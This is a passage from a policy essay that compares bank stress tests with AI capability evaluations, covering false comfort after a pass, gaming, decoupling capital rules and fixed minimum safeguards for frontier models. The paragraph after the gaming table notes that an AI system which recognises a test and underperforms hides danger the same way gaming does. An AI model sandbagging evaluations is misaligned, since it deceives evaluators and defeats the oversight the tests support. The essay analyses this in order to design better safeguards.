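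Some relaxation is reasonable after a pass, because a pass cuts the chance of danger by a factor of about 2.1. Someone who accepted the original risk could let $k$ rise to 2.1 without making the average passing system riskier than the average system was before testing. Total harm would then be 8.5, still below 10, because the flagged systems do no harm. Testing backfires in this example only if people relax more than a pass justifies, though a fairly small excess is enough.

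The margin disappears if flagged systems still do some harm, which might happen when a developer releases them with safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. If the 6 that the test catches do 30% of their usual harm, they add 1.8, and the limit on $k$ falls to 2.05. Total harm would then slightly exceed 10 even if people relaxed only as far as a pass justifies.

Gaming lowers the limit too. The table returns to the assumption that flagged systems do no harm, and holds false alarms at 9.

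| Dangerous systems caught, out of 10 | Chance that a passing system is dangerous | Limit on $k$ | Total harm if $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 2.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6.9% | 1.7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 1.25 | 16 |

Without testing, harm is 10. If gaming hides just two of the systems that the test would have caught, a useful test becomes harmful. If people knew about the gaming, they would trust a pass less, and $k$ would fall. But successful gaming is hard to detect, so people will probably go on relaxing as before. An AI system that recognises a test and underperforms has the same effect, even if its developer is honest.

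### What would happen without the test

The value of $k$ depends on what people would have done without the test. A bank stays open whether or not anyone tests it, so a pass mostly affects how much the bank pays its shareholders and how closely others watch it.

A pass can make a much bigger difference to an AI system. Suppose harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If competition would have led the developer to release the system to everyone anyway, a pass changes little, so $k$ is close to 1 and the test prevents about 60% of the harm. But if the developer would have limited an untested system to a tenth of its potential users, and a pass opens it to everyone, $k$ is 10 and total harm is 40, four times as much as without the test.

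The same test can be useful when developers are racing each other and harmful when they would otherwise be cautious. People who disagree about whether to rely on capability tests may agree on how accurate the tests are but disagree on what developers would do without them.

### When discipline can rescue a poor test

Testing can also make firms safer before they get their results. Suppose that being tested leads every firm to hold more protection, which multiplies the harm from every dangerous system by $d$, a number below 1. Testing then reduces harm when

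$$(1-c)\,k\,d < 1$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, total harm without discipline would be 12. If the extra protection prevents a quarter of the harm, $d$ is 0.75 and the total falls to 9, so testing now helps. Even a test that catches only 1 dangerous system in 10 can help. With $k = 1.2$, this test raises total harm to 10.8 without discipline but lowers it to 8.1 with the same extra protection.

If the test catches nothing, the condition becomes $kd < 1$, meaning the extra protection must more than offset the relaxation that follows a pass. This version of the argument from precedent does not rely on the test being accurate, but it needs several other things to be true.

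The protection has to work against dangers that the test misses, because the systems it misses are the ones still causing harm. Bank capital protects against such dangers, but a hedge that pays out only in the test's scenario doesn't. Firms that expect to pass must also have a reason to hold the protection, and Dexia had no such reason. They must keep it between tests and face a penalty they can't waive if they don't.

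It must also be hard to get the same protection more directly. Otherwise the test has to justify itself by finding dangerous systems.

### Do the bank tests still earn their cost?

In a 2026 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, a British research centre, Til Schuermann calls stress testing the biggest driver of higher bank capital in the US. American banks' common equity rose from $486 billion at the end of 2006, or 4.8% of their assets of about $10.1 trillion, to $2.1 trillion at the end of 2024, or 8.9% of about $23.6 trillion. Neither these figures nor the Federal Reserve's own show how much of the increase came from stress tests rather than other rules.

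Schuermann also values what supervisors learn from the tests about banks' data, models and management, though he thinks they often underuse it. Because the tests take so much work, he would run them every year only for the largest and most complex banks. He wants at least three scenarios, since interest rates can't rise and fall in the same one.

David Aikman, a former Bank of England official, is more critical in another essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). He argues that supervisors now use stress tests to certify that banks are safe and learn little from them. His main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test, which assumed a fall in global growth about seven standard deviations below its historical average. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by five to six percentage points in the test, and no major bank missed its target. But a measure based on share prices suggested that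 the banks would be £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital in a severe stock market fall.

He attributes such results partly to the tests' assumptions that banks can still borrow, though at a higher price, and that panic doesn't spread through the financial system. He adds that supervisors have a reason to prefer good results, because bad ones would raise questions about their own work. He contrasts the British results with a 2020 test by the International Monetary Fund, which doesn't supervise banks. In that test, about 30% of the world's most important banks fell below a capital ratio of 8%.

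Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The 2021 scenario was about as severe as the real collapse of 2020, so "seven standard deviations" partly shows how badly historical averages describe a crisis. The fall in capital was also larger than the 1.6 points in the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, and the IMF used a different scenario. Dividends provide better evidence. The tests assume that banks will cut them under stress, but the Bank of England thought it necessary to restrict them during the pandemic.

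Aikman also thinks repeated good news may lead banks and investors to take more risk or spend less on watching for rare disasters. This is false comfort, but he doesn't measure it, so we can't tell from his essay whether $k$ for banks is 1.1 or 3. Officials sometimes present a pass as reassurance. When all 32 banks passed in June, Michelle Bowman said the results "underscore the strength of the banking system", according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

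Both writers would keep the tests, and both recommend more exploratory scenarios and more reverse tests like the ECB's. Aikman would also have banks report how their capital responds to separate shocks, such as a given fall in commercial property prices. The Bank of England has kept testing too, and in November 2024 it replaced its 2015 framework with a new approach. In *The future of stress testing*, a speech for the Bank, Benjamin calls this approach a significant step forward.

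### Decoupling

If supervisors use tests mainly to explore risks, they need another way to set banks' capital requirements. Under decoupling, they use a fixed rule. Tarullo proposed in 2024 that the Federal Reserve abolish the stress capital buffer, give large banks a fixed buffer above the present 2.5% floor, and keep the annual test as a source of information. Barr made a similar proposal in 2025, which would leave the buffer at 2.5% for most banks outside the largest and most interconnected group and add a requirement linked to trading risks.

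They both accept that a fixed rule would be less sensitive to each bank's risks. In the earlier example, a severe recession would lower the two banks' capital ratios by 2.5 and 5 percentage points. If both banks had to hold the 4.5% minimum plus a fixed buffer of 3.75%, the average of those declines, each would start with a ratio of 8.25%. Ignoring dividends, the safer bank would end the recession at 5.75% and the riskier one at 3.25%, below the minimum. Tarullo expects the debate over a fixed buffer to start from an average or range of past buffers, so this problem would probably arise.

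His figures suggest that a well-designed rule could avoid much of it. In each year from 2020 to 2023, between 13 and 16 of the 34 banks had buffers at the 2.5% floor, so the test added nothing to their requirements. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which trade heavily, had buffers above 4% every year, and a permanent surcharge on trading could reflect that. A fixed rule would work less well for a bank like Citigroup, whose buffer rose above 4% only in 2023.

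For such cases the Federal Reserve could issue a capital directive, an order for one bank to hold more capital. Barr would use this power only in exceptional circumstances. Tarullo warns that if directives became routine, banks would lobby over them as they now do over the test, and the public would see less of the process.

In return for no longer basing capital requirements on the stress test, the Federal Reserve could run several scenarios a year and change its models quickly. It could also run a special test in a crisis without seeming to admit that the regular one was wrong. A later board that wanted lower requirements would have to propose them openly, whereas at present it can choose a milder scenario. Banks would also gain less from gaming the test.

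Banks would also have less reason to take a decoupled test seriously than they did when the test could block their payouts. Tarullo adds that the test has occupied many of the Federal Reserve's best staff and, at important points, its governors. He expects senior people at both the banks and the Fed to give a decoupled test less attention, so a test run in a crisis might be more timely but less well done.

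Tarullo reluctantly leans towards decoupling. He would prefer a demanding test with several scenarios that still set capital requirements, but he doubts that the Federal Reserve could sustain one. He wrote that if the test became completely predictable, its expense and the false confidence it might create would probably outweigh its small advantage over a fixed rule. The rules of September 2026 make the test more predictable, though the second market shock for trading banks makes it less so.

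Decoupling protects banks only if the fixed requirements rise to replace what the test now adds, and they may not. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) opposed three proposals that he said would lower banks' common equity when combined with the changes to the stress test.

The buffers that the Federal Reserve kept in the 2026 freeze came from earlier tests, not a new fixed rule, so the freeze was not a trial of decoupling.

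### Fixed safeguards for AI systems

An AI version of decoupling would give every frontier system the same minimum safeguards, such as protection against theft and a waiting period before release, regardless of its test results. Developers and governments would still run tests to learn what the systems can do.

Developers' current policies can also take effect before a test finds a danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which extends the safeguards for Critical models to any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. OpenAI also promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. These terms are demanding, but they don't protect against a capability that both the tests and the forecasts miss.

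The earlier example shows when fixed safeguards would do better than the test. Suppose strong safeguards cost 1 per system and developers apply them only to the 15 flagged systems, for a total of 15. With $k = 2$, total harm is 8. For the same money, developers could apply lighter safeguards, costing 0.15 per system, to all 100 systems. Nobody would relax after a pass, so these safeguards would match the test if they prevented 20% of the harm.

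If passes caused no false comfort, the test would reduce harm to 4, and the lighter safeguards would have to prevent 60% of the harm to match it. The case for fixed safeguards therefore depends on both how people react to a pass and how good the safeguards are. Developers could also use the test and the lighter safeguards together, at roughly twice the cost. If the safeguards prevented 20% of the harm from the systems the test missed, total harm with $k = 2$ would be 6.4.

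A regulator would also have to decide which systems to cover. One option is to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, as the EU's AI Act does. A US executive order, since revoked, set a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations for reporting, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. An AI system can't lower this figure by underperforming in a test, but a developer can keep a training run just below the threshold, and better training methods can produce a dangerous system with less computation. Regulators would have to update the threshold, whereas OFHEO failed to update the parameters of its test.

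The loss of sensitivity would be more serious for AI than for banking. Tarullo could start from a dozen years of stress test results when setting a fixed buffer, but AI regulators have no comparable record. Safeguards designed for an ordinary frontier model would probably have been too weak for Astra, and safeguards strong enough for Astra might waste money on most other models.

A regulator would therefore need something like a capital directive, a power to order stronger safeguards for an individual model when a test reveals a serious danger. The European Commission already has such a power. Developers and regulators could still use test results to add safeguards, but not to take a model below the minimum. A false pass would then do less damage, because people would have fewer precautions to drop.

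Getting senior staff to focus on the tests could be a problem here too. A developer that gains little from passing has less reason to make a test easy, but also less reason to pay for good elicitation. The regulator might have to require a minimum amount of testing, or demand stronger safeguards when a developer tests too little, as Mehta's scheme does.

Some existing proposals contain parts of this idea. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would be a fixed safeguard. Le Pogam objects that such rules favour richer companies, and this objection would also apply to other fixed safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes limits on who may use which capabilities, and argues that a capability threshold alone can't stop an AI system from going rogue. But it would let regulators assign access using developers' existing thresholds and evaluations, so if an evaluation missed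 a dangerous capability, the wrong people could get access to it.
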